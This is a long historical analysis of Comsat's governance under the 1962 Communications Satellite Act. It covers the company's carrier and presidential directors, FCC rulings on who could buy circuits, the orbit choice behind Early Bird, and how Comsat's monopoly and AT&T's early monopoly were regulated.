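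Under section 403, the Attorney General could ask a federal court to stop Comsat from doing anything "inconsistent with the policy and purposes" of the Act. This made Comsat's mission enforceable, which is unusual, since an ordinary company's stated purpose gives the government no such right. But Comsat's purposes were so broad and so often in tension that it could defend many decisions by citing one of them. For example, it could justify a high price by the cost of serving poor countries. Levin worried that Comsat might likewise cite its public goals in antitrust cases to excuse restraints on competition. Only the Attorney General could sue under section 403, so it did not help a customer or a foreign government if the administration was content.

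Section 404 required annual reports to Congress from the President on the national programme, from the company on its operations, and from the FCC on competition and the company's capital structure. In section 301, Congress reserved the right to repeal or amend the Act at any time. It later used this right to change the rules for electing the board, as JAXA's *Space Law* shows. Such a correction would have been much harder if the charter had left the board's composition to a private agreement.

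### The first owners

Kennedy appointed the incorporators, who also served as the first board. In a letter written after the Act, he told them that their prime consideration in selling the stock should be "the widest possible ownership by private investors". They set the price at $20, far below the legal maximum, and limited each non-carrier to a much smaller holding than the Act allowed. In June 1964 the company sold 10 million shares for $200 million. According to David Melamed, the company secretary who wrote the prospectus, it raised that much to cover the more expensive kind of system, because it did not yet know which orbit it would use (COMSAT History Project, *Interview with David Melamed*, 1985).

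| Owner | Share of all stock, 1964 |
|---|---|
| AT&T | 29% |
| International Telephone and Telegraph (ITT) | 10.5% |
| General Telephone & Electronics | 3.5% |
| RCA Communications | 2.5% |

The public sale met its aim. By August the company had 130,000 stockholders (Johnson, 1964, *Remarks to Members of the Communications Satellite Corporation Board*). Ownership among the carriers was much more concentrated. The company had used an FCC formula to reduce AT&T's allocation, but AT&T still held more than half of the carriers' allotment. Under ordinary majority voting, it could have chosen all six of the carriers' directors, so the limit of three directors mattered from the start.

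These rules on shares and votes were the internal controls that Levin considered the most important feature of the Act. Congress did not expect competition to discipline Comsat, so it tried to produce some of the effects of competition through the choice of owners and directors. Investors who wanted profits from satellites were meant to resist carriers who wanted to protect their cables. Levin considered limits on votes and shareholdings fairly easy to write. Limiting the influence of a dominant customer was harder, and AT&T and the government were expected to be Comsat's two largest customers. No matter how few directors it elected, AT&T could move its calls back to its own cables, which would leave Comsat with idle satellites and higher costs per call. Levin doubted that anything short of a second satellite system would remove that power.

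## Did Comsat's board serve its public purpose?

Comsat's board did little to settle the conflicts of interest that Congress had built into it. Directors from the telephone and telegraph carriers left the room when their employers' interests came up. There is no sign that the President's appointees opposed anyone. The most serious conflict, over who could sell satellite circuits to the US government, went to the FCC, which mostly sided with the carriers.

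### What Levin expected

In 1965 Levin described several ways the carriers might misuse their part-ownership of Comsat. If circuits ran short, Comsat might give its owners preference, although he expected it to have spare capacity for years. He thought a more immediate danger was that Comsat might unfairly charge its owners less than it charged outsiders who wanted circuits for their own use. He suggested a uniform price for all major users as one safeguard.

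Most of the large carriers also had subsidiaries or affiliates that made communications equipment. Comsat might design its satellites to suit these manufacturers, and a manufacturer with a seat on the board would know Comsat's plans before its competitors did. Levin saw that carriers might even accept inflated equipment prices, because they could pass the higher cost of using the satellites on to the public while their unregulated manufacturers kept the profit.

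He also worried that AT&T, though it could elect only three directors, might dominate the board by colluding with another carrier and an equipment maker. AT&T had invested heavily in cables and was committed to lower-orbit satellites, so it had reasons to hold back better technology.

The evidence on suppliers is fairly reassuring, though incomplete. By early 1965 Comsat had given contracts to AT&T, RCA and a company working with ITT, but also to Hughes Aircraft, which was not a carrier. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Jerome Breslow* (1984), Breslow, the company secretary, described a board committee that reviewed contracts with affiliated companies and checked whether AT&T, as a big customer and shareholder, was getting a better deal than it should. Breslow did not mention any contract that the committee blocked, so the interview is better evidence that the board was cautious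 than that its reviews were effective.

Comsat's first satellite, Early Bird, used the high synchronous orbit that ITT's chief scientist had recommended to Congress, although AT&T had advocated a lower one.

### The carriers' directors

In the early years, AT&T held three of the six carrier seats, ITT held two and Hawaiian Telephone held one. These companies were Comsat's customers and competitors as well as its owners. Ted Westfall, who held one of ITT's seats, was also responsible for ITT's international communications business. He said in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Ted Westfall* (1985) that there was "no question" that this was a conflict of interest.

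Whenever the discussion came close to a disputed subject, Westfall and the other carrier directors left. He considered this normal practice on any board, and said it let the remaining directors talk freely. But he disliked having to go to the FCC or the White House to insist that Comsat stay within its charter while he was also one of its directors.

Comsat's work in Latin America also angered Westfall. In Peru, ITT owned the telephone company in the Lima area and handled the international traffic. John Johnson, who ran Comsat's international business, promoted a government-owned ground station there without consulting ITT. Westfall said Johnson did the same in Panama and elsewhere. This complaint is good evidence that ITT had not captured Comsat, because even with two directors and a tenth of the shares, ITT could not get Comsat's managers to consult it before they helped a government take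 its business.

Westfall eventually decided that the seats were useless to ITT, because they gave it no say in the policies it cared about. He also found it less awkward to argue with Comsat's managers as an outsider. When ITT sold half of its shares, he recommended selling the rest and leaving the board. ITT's chairman refused, but agreed a year later. ITT had paid $20 a share and sold at around $60.

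Having directors leave the room when they had a conflict kept competitors out of Comsat's decisions, but it also deprived the board of their expertise. Westfall, one of the few directors who knew the business well enough to notice waste, thought Comsat employed far too many people at its ground stations, which the carriers partly owned. He did not challenge the stations' budget as a director because of his conflict. After leaving the board, he refused to approve it on ITT's behalf, and Comsat's chief operating officer took him on a tour of the stations. In Puerto Rico they found antenna de-icing equipment that Westfall guessed had cost a quarter of a million dollars. Comsat then cut the stations' staff.

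#### How active was the board?

Westfall called the board "absolutely passive" and said nobody questioned the spending charts unless he did. He believed he cast the only dissenting vote in his five years on the board, against a project he thought too expensive. He also proposed returning half the company's capital to shareholders so that managers would not be tempted into businesses they did not understand, but no other director supported him.

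Others remembered a much busier board. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Joseph McConnell* (1985), McConnell, who chaired the board until 1979, said it was more involved in operations than most boards because Comsat lacked experienced businessmen. Breslow recalled that until about 1978 the directors had to approve every expense above $100,000. He added that the staff usually dealt with objections before a vote, so a unanimous decision did not mean everyone had agreed from the start.

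McConnell and Breslow knew the board mainly after Westfall had left, which may partly explain why the accounts differ. Both accounts can also be true, because a board can approve every antenna without anyone questioning details such as a de-icer on an antenna in the tropics.

#### What AT&T contributed

The best argument for including the carriers is that AT&T helped Comsat abroad. European governments ran their own telephone systems and were unsure whether to deal with the new company. Joseph Charyk, Comsat's president, told Breslow that a key step was getting AT&T to tell these governments that it backed satellites and would use them. Westfall of ITT, a competitor of AT&T, gave AT&T even more credit. He said it made all the arrangements and could have blocked Comsat in Britain and France.

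Comsat clearly needed AT&T's support, but AT&T may not have needed seats on Comsat's board to give it. According to Breslow, the European effort began before the carriers joined the board in 1964. AT&T already knew that it would be able to buy shares, which may have helped. Westfall thought AT&T's main motive was public relations, because it had a telephone monopoly to defend and did not want to be seen fighting satellites. An AT&T executive who had worked on the 1962 Act told the COMSAT History Project that his side was "attempting to protect the interests of us and the United States".

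When AT&T later left the board, Comsat hired one of its former directors, Jim Dingman, as a consultant. Breslow noticed no sharp change in how the board worked. By then Comsat had built up its own expertise, so this does not prove it could have managed without AT&T's directors in 1964.

### The President's directors

President Johnson filled the three government seats with prominent people: Frederic Donner, the head of General Motors; George Meany, the country's leading trade unionist; and Clark Kerr, the head of the University of California. Kerr attended only one meeting, because his university's governing body met on the same day of the month and neither board would reschedule. Johnson replaced him with another educator, William Hagerty.

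There is little evidence about what these directors did, and it comes mostly from people recalling the period many years later. The Act assigned them no special tasks, and Breslow said they owed the company the same legal duties as every other director. He thought they were mindful of Comsat's role in representing the United States, but he described no instructions from the White House or reports to it.

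The company itself sent the formal reports to the President. Charyk submitted one in June 1970, as the Act required, and Flanigan (1970), a presidential assistant, replied with thanks and congratulations. Someone may have studied the report, but Comsat's managers wrote it, so it could not replace an independent account from the boardroom.

The directors appointed by the President received the same board papers as the other directors, but Westfall doubted that they could make much use of them. He asked what people who were not experts in communications were going to question the management about. He remembered Donner correcting the wording of quarterly reports and doing useful work on the pension plan, but could not remember Meany ever speaking in a meeting.

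Breslow had a much higher opinion of both men. He said that listening to Donner was like getting a business degree, and that Meany was very effective because Comsat was "a highly political company". Meany may well have done his work outside meetings. But these were services to Comsat, and any company would like a director with influence in Washington. They do not show that either man restrained the carriers or the managers on the public's behalf.

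Neither Breslow nor Westfall described a presidential director voting against the majority. The clearest later dissent that Breslow recalled came from John Johnson, by then a director, who refused to support a partnership with IBM. Levin had wondered whether the FCC would look more closely at decisions that the government's directors opposed. If those directors never opposed a decision, the FCC never had that reason to look more closely.

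Presidents also left the seats empty for long periods. One fell vacant in 1974, and the Senate never confirmed the man nominated to fill it. Meany was the only presidential director from January 1977, when Donner retired, until March 1979. When it announced Donner's reappointment, the White House (1975) still described a board with six carrier directors, although Congress had changed that rule six years earlier. Breslow saw a move towards political appointments from 1979, beginning with a campaign worker and a friend of President Carter, but did not think this hurt the company.

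### Who could buy from Comsat?

Congress had allowed Comsat to sell circuits to carriers and to "authorized users, including the United States Government", but never defined an authorised user. If Comsat could sell only to carriers, it would be a wholesaler, but if it could sell to anyone, it would compete with the carriers, which gave it most of its business.

In the spring of 1965 several businesses, including news agencies, a television network and an airline, asked the FCC how they could buy circuits directly. Comsat's first price list, filed on 28 May, covered only carriers, but Comsat said that it expected to add any other customers the FCC authorised. The FCC opened an inquiry in June, and the participants disagreed sharply:

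- The carriers argued that Comsat could sell only to carriers, with the government as a possible exception.
- Businesses that wanted circuits argued that the FCC should approve direct sales whenever these were in the public interest.
- The General Services Administration, which buys supplies and services for federal agencies, argued that Comsat could serve the government whenever the government wished.
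- Comsat agreed about the government. It also wanted to serve other customers if the carriers failed to provide a service, if a new service was still in development, or if the FCC found that the public would benefit.

In July 1966 the FCC (1966) rejected the carriers' legal argument that only carriers could be authorised users, because Congress had named the government as one and the government is not a carrier. But as a matter of policy, the FCC gave the carriers most of what they wanted. Comsat would be "primarily a carrier's carrier". It could sell directly only in unique or exceptional circumstances, which included a carrier's unexplained refusal to meet a reasonable request. The government could buy directly in somewhat wider circumstances, for unique needs or in the national interest, but only where the carriers could not meet the need effectively.

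#### Why the FCC protected the carriers

The FCC mainly argued that the competition would be unfair. Carriers could not launch their own satellites for international service, so they had to rent circuits from Comsat. Comsat apparently planned to charge carriers and other customers about the same, which would leave carriers no margin for reselling circuits. This was very close to the uniform price that Levin had recommended. A uniform price protects outsiders well while the seller remains a wholesaler, but it can drive resellers out once the seller also competes for retail customers.

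The FCC had already dealt with a similar problem in a 1964 case about a new Atlantic cable. AT&T had proposed to lease circuits to telegraph companies at the same price it charged their customers. Westfall recalled that AT&T wanted $100,000 a year for a channel that had cost $200,000 in total. The FCC made AT&T share ownership of the cable and barred it from future leasing of international circuits for combined voice and data. AT&T probably did not simply control the 1966 decision, since the FCC had recently ruled against it even though it was the strongest carrier. The 1966 decision, like the 1964 one, protected AT&T's smaller rivals.

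Those rivals had a lot to lose. In 1965, only about 600 leased circuits, lines that one customer rents full-time, connected the United States with overseas points. But they cost little extra to run, so most of the rent was profit. The international telegraph companies earned $20.2 million from leased circuits that year, and their combined profit before tax was $20.3 million.

| Carrier, 1965 ($ million) | Total revenue | Profit before tax | Revenue from leased circuits | Part paid by US government |
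|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCA Communications | 51.1 | 11.5 | 11.4 | 6.4 |
| ITT World Communications | 29.8 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| Western Union International | 18.1 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Hawaiian Telephone (overseas services) | 14.3 | Not available | 4.7 | 4.6 |

The FCC feared that the carriers would have to raise prices for everyone else if they lost this income. Americans exchanged millions of telephone calls and telegrams a year with people abroad, and Comsat did not offer to handle any of them. The concern for these customers was reasonable, but the policy also meant that the government, which paid over 70 percent of leased-circuit revenue, would keep helping to pay for the carriers' other services.

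#### Who gained?

The carriers gained immediately because they kept their most profitable customers, but the public would gain only if the carriers passed on the savings from satellites. The FCC told the carriers to revise their prices promptly and threatened to act if they did not, but it didn't specify an amount or a deadline.

The government lost some of its freedom to choose a supplier. The FCC replied that large customers needed both cables and satellites for safety, and might pay less on average if one carrier supplied both. Lower average prices were possible, but the government's own purchasing agency had asked to be able to choose its supplier.

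The FCC also argued that Comsat would lose nothing, since it would earn about the same from a circuit whoever rented it. This was true of the rent on each circuit, but a company without its own customers depends on other companies to sell its product. When Comsat tried to lease 30 circuits directly to the federal government, ITT objected that Comsat was trying to take over ITT's customers, and Comsat lost the case.

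Westfall said that Comsat's managers never gave up, and that in the late 1960s they tried to persuade the White House to let Comsat take over the other carriers' overseas facilities. He wrote to Clay Whitehead, the official in charge, setting out the history of the 1962 Act, and sent copies all over Washington. AT&T eventually joined the opposition, and Whitehead dropped the idea. Westfall's practice of leaving Comsat's boardroom did not limit his campaign, which he conducted outside it.

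The exception for unusual government needs had some effect. Comsat supplied circuits directly to NASA for the Apollo missions, including links to ships and some lines below the normal commercial standard. In 1969 NASA approached the carriers about extending the service, and Comsat objected. Clark (1969), in *Memorandum for Mr. Whitehead*, forwarded a letter in which the President's telecommunications office told the FCC that the direct contract should continue in the national interest. The office concluded that bringing in the carriers would have no benefits.

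### How the carriers left

The 1962 Act gave the carriers six of the twelve elected directors, regardless of how many shares they owned. This was fair while they held half of the stock, but ITT made a large sale in 1967. Once ITT had sold its entire 10.5 percent stake, the carriers would together own less than 40 percent of the stock but still choose half of the elected directors. Breslow recalled that Comsat itself asked Congress to correct this.

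In 1969 Congress linked the number of carrier directors to the carriers' share of the stock, so that the carriers would lose seats in steps as they sold shares. The amended text, which JAXA reproduces, kept the board at fifteen, including the President's three appointees. No single carrier could have more than three directors, as before. Breslow thought the number of carrier directors then fell to about four.

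AT&T kept its Comsat shares until the FCC gave it a reason to sell. In 1972, while opening domestic satellite services to private companies, the FCC decided that AT&T could lease satellite capacity from Comsat for its ordinary telephone network, but would have to sell all its Comsat shares before doing anything more ambitious with domestic satellites. AT&T had no immediate plans of that kind, but it sold its shares in June 1973. McConnell did not believe it would have sold without pressure from the FCC, though he thought the other carriers had sold simply for the profit.

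Shareholders elected directors in May, so AT&T could have filled three seats for a year and then sold its stake a month later. Instead it let Comsat's managers suggest the candidates, and the company explained this publicly. The new shareholders therefore did not start with three directors loyal to AT&T, although they had not chosen these directors either.

The FCC also put conditions on Comsat's domestic business with AT&T. According to the order reproduced by JAXA, if Comsat chose to serve AT&T, it had to remain a wholesaler and lease to AT&T on the same terms as to other carriers. By requiring equal prices and keeping Comsat out of the retail market at once, the FCC avoided the problem it had faced in 1966.

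### Which safeguard worked?

AT&T owned about 58 percent of the carriers' original shares, enough under cumulative voting to elect about four of their six directors. The limit of three directors for each carrier prevented this. But such a limit matters most when directors disagree and decide by counting votes, which Comsat's board seldom did. Nobody can say how AT&T would have behaved with a fourth director, so the limit may still have prevented trouble. It also took little effort to apply, and there is little sign that it did any harm.

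The FCC had much more effect, because it decided what Comsat could sell and to whom. It did not clearly protect the public better than the board did. In 1966 it protected the carriers' income first and left lower prices for later. But it heard every side and published its reasons and figures, so outsiders could judge its decision, whereas they could not judge what was said in Comsat's boardroom.

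Only selling the shares ended the conflict of ownership, and AT&T sold its shares only under pressure from the FCC, nine years after Comsat first sold stock. AT&T remained a major customer. Breslow said in 1984 that many people at Comsat still thought the company's best interests might lie in cooperating with AT&T, which by then had not had a director on the board for eleven years.

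## Did Comsat speed up or slow down satellite communications?

Comsat probably connected most of the world by satellite sooner than AT&T would have. Inside the United States, arguments about which organizations, including Comsat, could own satellites delayed them by several years. Comsat's international success owed a lot to a technical choice it made in 1964, when it had no customers and AT&T thought the choice was wrong.

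### Two kinds of orbit

In July 1960 AT&T announced a plan for 50 satellites, 3,000 to 6,000 miles up, and 26 ground stations around the world, according to Invention & Technology's *Telstar*. Satellites at that height move across the sky, so continuous service requires many of them. Each ground station also needs more than one large moving antenna to pick up the next satellite as the last one sets. The antenna that AT&T built in Maine for Telstar, its experimental satellite, weighed 370 tons.

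Hughes Aircraft preferred the geostationary orbit, 22,300 miles above the equator, where a satellite circles the Earth once a day and so stays over the same spot. Ground antennas don't have to track it, and three such satellites can cover everything except the polar regions. Hughes had turned to satellites after losing military work. According to Whalen's *The Rise and Fall of COMSAT*, the US Air Force cancelled an interceptor aircraft in 1959, which led Hughes to lay off a fifth of its employees. A manager had already asked the engineer Harold Rosen to look for new markets, and Rosen and his colleague Donald Williams began designing a simple, light geostationary satellite. Hughes later built three of them for NASA under the name Syncom, and the second worked in July 1963.

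The main drawback of geostationary satellites was delay. A radio signal takes about a quarter of a second to reach one and return to the ground, so a caller waits an extra half-second for a reply. With a satellite 6,000 miles up, the extra wait can be little more than a tenth of a second. The longer delay also makes echoes audible. AT&T tested the effect on callers and concluded that they would not accept it. Levin noted that lower orbits also used radio frequencies more efficiently, as the 1962 Act required.

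### Comsat's bet

In *Interview with Joseph V. Charyk* (Safely, 1985), Charyk recalled that before he became Comsat's president, Eugene Fubini, a Defense Department expert, told him that both low-orbit and geostationary systems were sure to lose money. The lower orbits needed 25 or 30 satellites and expensive ground stations, and Fubini expected a geostationary satellite to last only 18 months.

Reiger, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, agreed about the lower orbits but thought geostationary satellites could last much longer. He considered AT&T's survey questions loaded. He also suspected AT&T liked the lower orbits because they required a few very large stations on the main routes, which AT&T could control without threatening its cables. Charyk hired him to plan Comsat's system.

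Comsat could make its choice because it had its own money. The carriers thought $200 million was too much to raise from shareholders and offered to lend the company whatever it later needed. Charyk and the chairman, Leo Welch, refused, because a company that depended on loans from AT&T would have had to build what AT&T wanted. One of the incorporators insisted on recording his vote against raising so much.

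In April 1964 Comsat ordered a geostationary satellite, later named Early Bird, from Hughes. According to Whalen's *Communications Satellites*, Comsat rejected a medium-orbit satellite that AT&T and RCA had jointly offered. Charyk thought the decision was fairly easy. A medium-orbit system would lose so much money for so long that Comsat might not survive, so the company needed the geostationary design to work. It called Early Bird "experimental/operational", which would let it describe a failure as an experiment.

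AT&T told Comsat that it expected calls over Early Bird to be unsatisfactory, but it agreed to rent up to 60 of the satellite's 240 circuits if the calls were good enough and the Europeans would use them. Other countries had their own reasons to want the higher orbit. The satellite expert Joseph Pelton told SpaceNews that Japan and Australia objected to a lower-orbit plan because it would probably interrupt service in their regions.

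Early Bird went into orbit on 6 April 1965 and began commercial service on 28 June. With suitable echo suppressors, most callers accepted the delay.

Comsat had invented neither design, but it could choose between them without any cables to protect or satellites to sell. It also ordered Early Bird five months before the carriers' directors joined its board. Those directors might have approved the order too, but because they weren't there, it is weak evidence that a board with six carrier directors out of fifteen would choose the technology that threatened the carriers.

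### Capacity and price

The company's anniversary history, *COMSAT at 10*, gives most of the figures for later satellites.

| Satellite or cable | First successful launch or opening | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| TAT-1, the first transatlantic telephone cable | 1956 | 36 calls |
| Early Bird (Intelsat I) | April 1965 | 240 circuits, or one television channel |
| Intelsat II | January 1967 | Slightly more than Early Bird, by Whalen's account |
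| Intelsat III | December 1968 | Five times Intelsat II |
| Intelsat IV | January 1971 | About 5,000 circuits, plus television |

Global coverage began on 1 July 1969, after Comsat moved a Pacific satellite to the Indian Ocean. This was less than seven years after the Act, even though the first Intelsat III launch failed in September 1968. By the end of 1972 there were ground stations in 49 countries, including Senegal, Madagascar, Pakistan and Peru. Comsat owned 49 percent of the company that built Nicaragua's station.

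These stations are good evidence that Comsat and its partners did more than serve the most profitable routes. But a country could not use the satellites without a station, and Whalen puts the cost of an early station at up to $10 million. Charyk recalled that some countries could not use more circuits because they could not afford the switching equipment.

Accounts differ on how Early Bird compared with cables. Whalen writes that it had almost ten times the capacity of submarine cables at about a tenth of the price, and Charyk said it had more circuits than all the Atlantic cables combined. *COMSAT at 10* says only that it raised transatlantic telephone capacity by nearly two-thirds, which would mean that cables already provided more than 360 circuits. This smallest estimate is the most believable, since Comsat had no reason to understate its satellite's capacity. Whalen's ratio makes more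 sense as a comparison with a single early cable.

Comsat first charged carriers $4,200 a month for its half of a circuit to Western Europe. If the European half cost the same, a whole circuit cost about $100,000 a year, which matches Whalen's figure for the early price. Comsat had cut its rates twice by the end of 1972. By the early 1990s, according to Whalen, a circuit cost a few thousand dollars and the price of a call had fallen from over $10 a minute to under $1. Better cables and competition between telephone companies probably contributed to the later part of that fall.

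The government, as a customer, also paid for some of this progress. Charyk said that ordinary telephone and telegraph business could not justify building Intelsat II. Comsat went ahead because NASA needed links for the Apollo missions. The company did not make an operating profit until the last quarter of 1967 and paid its first dividend in 1970.

### Were private companies held back?

Whalen argues in *The Origins of Satellite Communications, 1945-1965* that AT&T and Hughes developed most of the technology privately, and that a market existed before the government intervened. In September 1960, AT&T offered to launch an experimental satellite within 18 to 20 months and pay for it. NASA's administrator replied that the offer raised national policy questions that officials were still studying.

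NASA launched Telstar in July 1962, only two to four months later than AT&T had hoped, but on harsh terms. AT&T had spent about $50 million on the satellite and paid another $3 million for the launch, according to Invention & Technology. It also had to give NASA rights to any resulting patents, which NASA could license to AT&T's competitors for free. The government had therefore made private satellites less attractive even before Congress created Comsat.

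Many other companies could have built the hardware. Pelton (2025) names Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman among the aerospace firms with the skills, clean rooms and test laboratories to make commercial satellites. Running a worldwide service was much harder. Radiation destroyed Telstar's transistors one by one, and its command system failed after four months. A network of 50 similar satellites would have needed better protection or frequent replacements. AT&T might still have opened a limited Atlantic service before 1965, but its plan gave small countries little reason to join, because each ground station would have needed several huge antennas.

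Hughes is a better example for Whalen's case. He mentions that Hughes teamed up with General Telephone & Electronics in the early 1960s to build and operate a global system. If the government had not chosen one company, the two might have reached the same orbit as Comsat and competed with AT&T on price. But they would still have needed NASA's rockets, and NASA was already paying for Syncom. They would also have needed agreements with foreign telephone administrations, which doubted even Comsat until AT&T vouched for it.

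Comsat therefore probably achieved global coverage sooner than AT&T would have alone. It is much less certain that Comsat was faster than open competition would have been, because nobody tried that. Even Invention & Technology, which considers the 1962 Act a failure, says the international system worked "spectacularly well in many ways".

### Dividing traffic with cables

After Early Bird succeeded, AT&T still had reason to lay cables, because it could add their cost to its rate base and keep all the profit from them, whereas it shared Comsat's profit with other stockholders. Left alone, AT&T might have filled its cables first and sent only the remaining traffic by satellite.

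The FCC therefore tried to divide new traffic reasonably between cables and satellites. Charyk described a years-long dispute over the shares and over when to allow new cables. The carriers complained that they needed the FCC's approval before building a cable, whereas Intelsat ordered satellites freely and the FCC authorised Comsat's part afterwards.

There was a good practical argument for using both satellites and cables, since one could back up the other. In June 1965, ten days before its commercial opening, Early Bird carried traffic for a broken Atlantic cable. But dividing the traffic also kept the cheaper technology from winning the business on price. If satellites kept their price advantage until the late 1980s, as Whalen reports, customers paid extra for every cable circuit beyond what a sensible backup required. The carriers could reply that they were supporting Comsat whenever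 they rented satellite circuits while their own cables had room.

Charyk thought Comsat lost more growth when it was defeated over the 30 government circuits. The Defense Department wanted these Pacific circuits, and Comsat offered them at a fraction of the existing price, but the department ended up paying the carriers much more. Charyk believed that winning them would have led to orders elsewhere. He was hardly neutral, but his view is plausible because the department was already one of the largest users of international circuits.

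### The wait for domestic satellites

In 1965, the American Broadcasting Company (ABC) proposed a satellite to distribute television within the United States. Comsat made its own proposal to the FCC in August 1966. It then suggested a pilot system that would serve all carriers equally, so that the government could learn whether the country needed one satellite system or several.

A commission set up by President Johnson was sympathetic, but it reported only as he was leaving office, and the Nixon administration began a new study. In October 1969 a trade newsletter, preserved in the White House file *Domestic Satellite*, reported that Comsat had the money and was ready to start. In January 1970 the White House recommended letting any financially qualified organisation operate domestic satellites. The FCC adopted this "open skies" policy in 1972.

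Canada launched its own domestic satellite that year. Hughes built it, and RCA rented circuits on it until RCA could launch its own. The first American domestic satellite, Western Union's Westar I, went up in April 1974, nine years after Early Bird. Capacity then grew very fast. By the end of 1976, satellites over the United States had 120 transponders, each able to relay 1,500 telephone channels or one television channel. Whalen thinks cable television could not have grown as it did without these satellites.

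A pilot system approved in 1967 could perhaps have flown by 1970, so the delay probably lasted about four years. The FCC and two administrations caused most of it. Invention & Technology blames the 1962 Act, which is only partly fair, because the Act allowed domestic use of the satellite system and additional systems in the national interest, and the FCC opened the market while the Act was still in force.

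The Act did contribute by leaving Comsat's domestic rights unclear. While its executives sat on Comsat's board, AT&T openly maintained that Comsat's charter did not automatically cover domestic service.

### Keeping Comsat's businesses apart

Competitors also feared that Comsat would use income from its protected international business to charge unfairly low prices elsewhere. Charyk remembered them demanding a "ring of steel" around the international business. In 1973 Comsat put its domestic and maritime work into a separate subsidiary, Comsat General. Separate accounts help a regulator see whether international customers are paying for another service, though someone still has to decide how to divide shared costs such as laboratories and senior managers.

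The FCC restricted Comsat's partnerships too. According to Charyk, it made Comsat choose between leasing satellites to AT&T and running its own domestic system for everyone else. Comsat chose AT&T, which was sure to pay. Comsat then took a minority share in a venture with Lockheed and the telephone company MCI, but neither partner had enough money to build the satellites. IBM agreed to buy out Lockheed and MCI and own 55 percent of the venture, but the FCC would not let any partner hold more than 49 percent.

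Comsat had serious talks with about a dozen possible third partners. Henry Ford came to its offices to offer an investment, but Comsat turned him down because his company had an interest in satellites and competitors might have objected. It finally chose Aetna, an insurance company that knew nothing about communications, and the FCC quickly accepted the choice. The rule prevented IBM from dominating the venture, but it also favored partners that knew nothing about the business.

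Comsat had some success outside its original business, including the Marisat satellites it launched from 1976 for the US Navy and merchant ships. But under Intelsat's permanent agreements, it stopped managing the global system in February 1979. Whalen, in *Aerosat, A Case Study of Failure*, concludes that Comsat tried unsuccessfully for three decades to become more than a "monopoly sales agent for Intelsat in the United States". He blames changes in government policy and the company's lack of entrepreneurial talent.

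### How the monopoly ended

From 1986, Intelsat faced a private competitor, Pan American Satellite. In 1988 TAT-8, the first fibre-optic cable across the Atlantic, began to remove the satellites' price advantage. By 1998 the FCC considered most of Comsat's markets competitive and had stopped regulating its prices in the markets that produced about 92 percent of its Intelsat revenue (FCC 1999).

American customers still had to buy Intelsat capacity through Comsat, although the long-distance carriers wanted to buy it directly. *Response to COMSAT Arguments*, which takes the carriers' side, says Comsat charged on average more than twice Intelsat's price for voice circuits. Comsat replied that its costs justified the difference but, according to the same document, declined the FCC's invitation to provide detailed figures.

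Intelsat created a procedure in 1992 for customers to buy from it directly, and 94 other member countries allowed this before the United States did. The FCC's *Direct Access to the INTELSAT System* (1999) permitted direct purchases from 6 December 1999, and estimated that customers would save between 10 and 71 percent of Comsat's rates. Comsat could add a surcharge of 5.58 percent for its expenses as the US member, and would keep earning 14 to 18 percent on its investment in Intelsat. The small surcharge suggests that Comsat's duties as a member accounted for little of its mark-up.

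Congress confirmed direct access in the ORBIT Act of 17 March 2000 (U.S. Code, *Access to INTELSAT*). The savings came slowly, partly because the FCC had left the carriers' long-term contracts with Comsat in place. In 2002 WorldCom, one of those carriers, complained that American customers still had not received most of the benefits.

By then Comsat was no longer independent. On 31 July 2000 the FCC had approved the transfer of Comsat's licences to Lockheed Martin as part of a merger. In October 2002 the FCC's *Order and Authorization* (2002) let Intelsat take over ground-station and other licences from Lockheed Martin's Comsat business.

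### Would a review date have helped?

Congress could amend the 1962 Act at any time, but nothing required it to ask whether Comsat still needed its privileges. If Congress had reviewed the Act after ten years, in 1972, it would have found the global system complete. That review would have done little to speed up domestic satellites, because the FCC opened the domestic market that same year. To prevent the delay in domestic service, Congress would have needed to review the Act soon after Early Bird proved that the technology worked.

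Later reviews would have been more useful. By 1992 Intelsat had private competitors and fibre-optic cables crossed the Atlantic. Intelsat was ready to sell directly to customers, but American customers had to wait another seven years to buy from it that way.

A charter deadline could have frightened away the original investors. Comsat's 1964 prospectus already listed many risks, and a company that might lose its charter in 1972 would have been even harder to finance. Congress could have reduced this problem by setting an expiry date only for Comsat's exclusive right to sell Intelsat capacity in the United States. Shareholders would have kept their investment in the satellites and the return on it, while Comsat would have had to persuade Congress to renew the monopoly.

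## How was AT&T's monopoly governed, and what did that do to research?

AT&T's bargain with the government formed over about twenty years, through an antitrust settlement, a communications law and regulators' decisions, whereas Congress set out Comsat's duties in one Act. The bargain never put a government director on AT&T's board. AT&T kept a near-monopoly on American telephone service until 1984, and telephone bills paid for what was arguably the most inventive industrial laboratory in the world.

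### The bargain

AT&T faced serious competition after Alexander Graham Bell's patents began to expire in 1893 and thousands of independent telephone companies opened. Its market share fell from 95 percent in 1894 to 49 percent in 1907, according to *Remarks of FCC Commissioner Ajit Pai at TechFreedom's Forum* (Pai, 2013). Over the same years, the number of telephones rose from 270,000 to about six million. But rival networks did not connect with each other, so a business that wanted to reach everyone in town needed two telephones and paid two bills.

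Theodore Vail became AT&T's president in 1907 and promised "One System, One Policy, Universal Service". He used "universal service" to mean that every subscriber could call every other, not that everyone could afford a telephone. Under his plan, AT&T would run a single network and accept price regulation in place of competition. AT&T then began buying the independent telephone companies.

By 1913 AT&T faced an antitrust suit, and the Postmaster General wanted the government to own the long-distance lines. On 19 December AT&T vice-president Nathan Kingsbury sent the Attorney General a letter that became known as the Kingsbury Commitment. In it, AT&T promised to sell its stake in Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies and let independents connect to its long-distance lines. President Wilson was pleased that the company would "volunteer to adjust the business to the conditions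 of competition" (*Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds*, 1913).

The promise about long-distance lines was worth very little. According to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*, it covered only exchanges more than fifty miles apart, when about 95 percent of calls travelled less than that. Each call cost ten cents more than the normal price, and AT&T's customers could not call the independents back.

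The ban on purchases had more effect. History of Computer Communications' *Monopoly Asserted* reports that AT&T bought about 136,000 telephone connections in 1912 but only 108,000 in the next four years combined. The fall began before Kingsbury's letter, probably because the Attorney General had asked AT&T in 1912 to hold back pending deals. Purchases rose to 132,000 in 1917, when the Justice Department began to let AT&T buy a competitor if it sold an equal number of connections elsewhere. These exchanges helped the independents survive but left a single company in each area. Congress ended the ban in 1921, and by 1934 the Interstate Commerce Commission had approved 271 of 274 proposed purchases.

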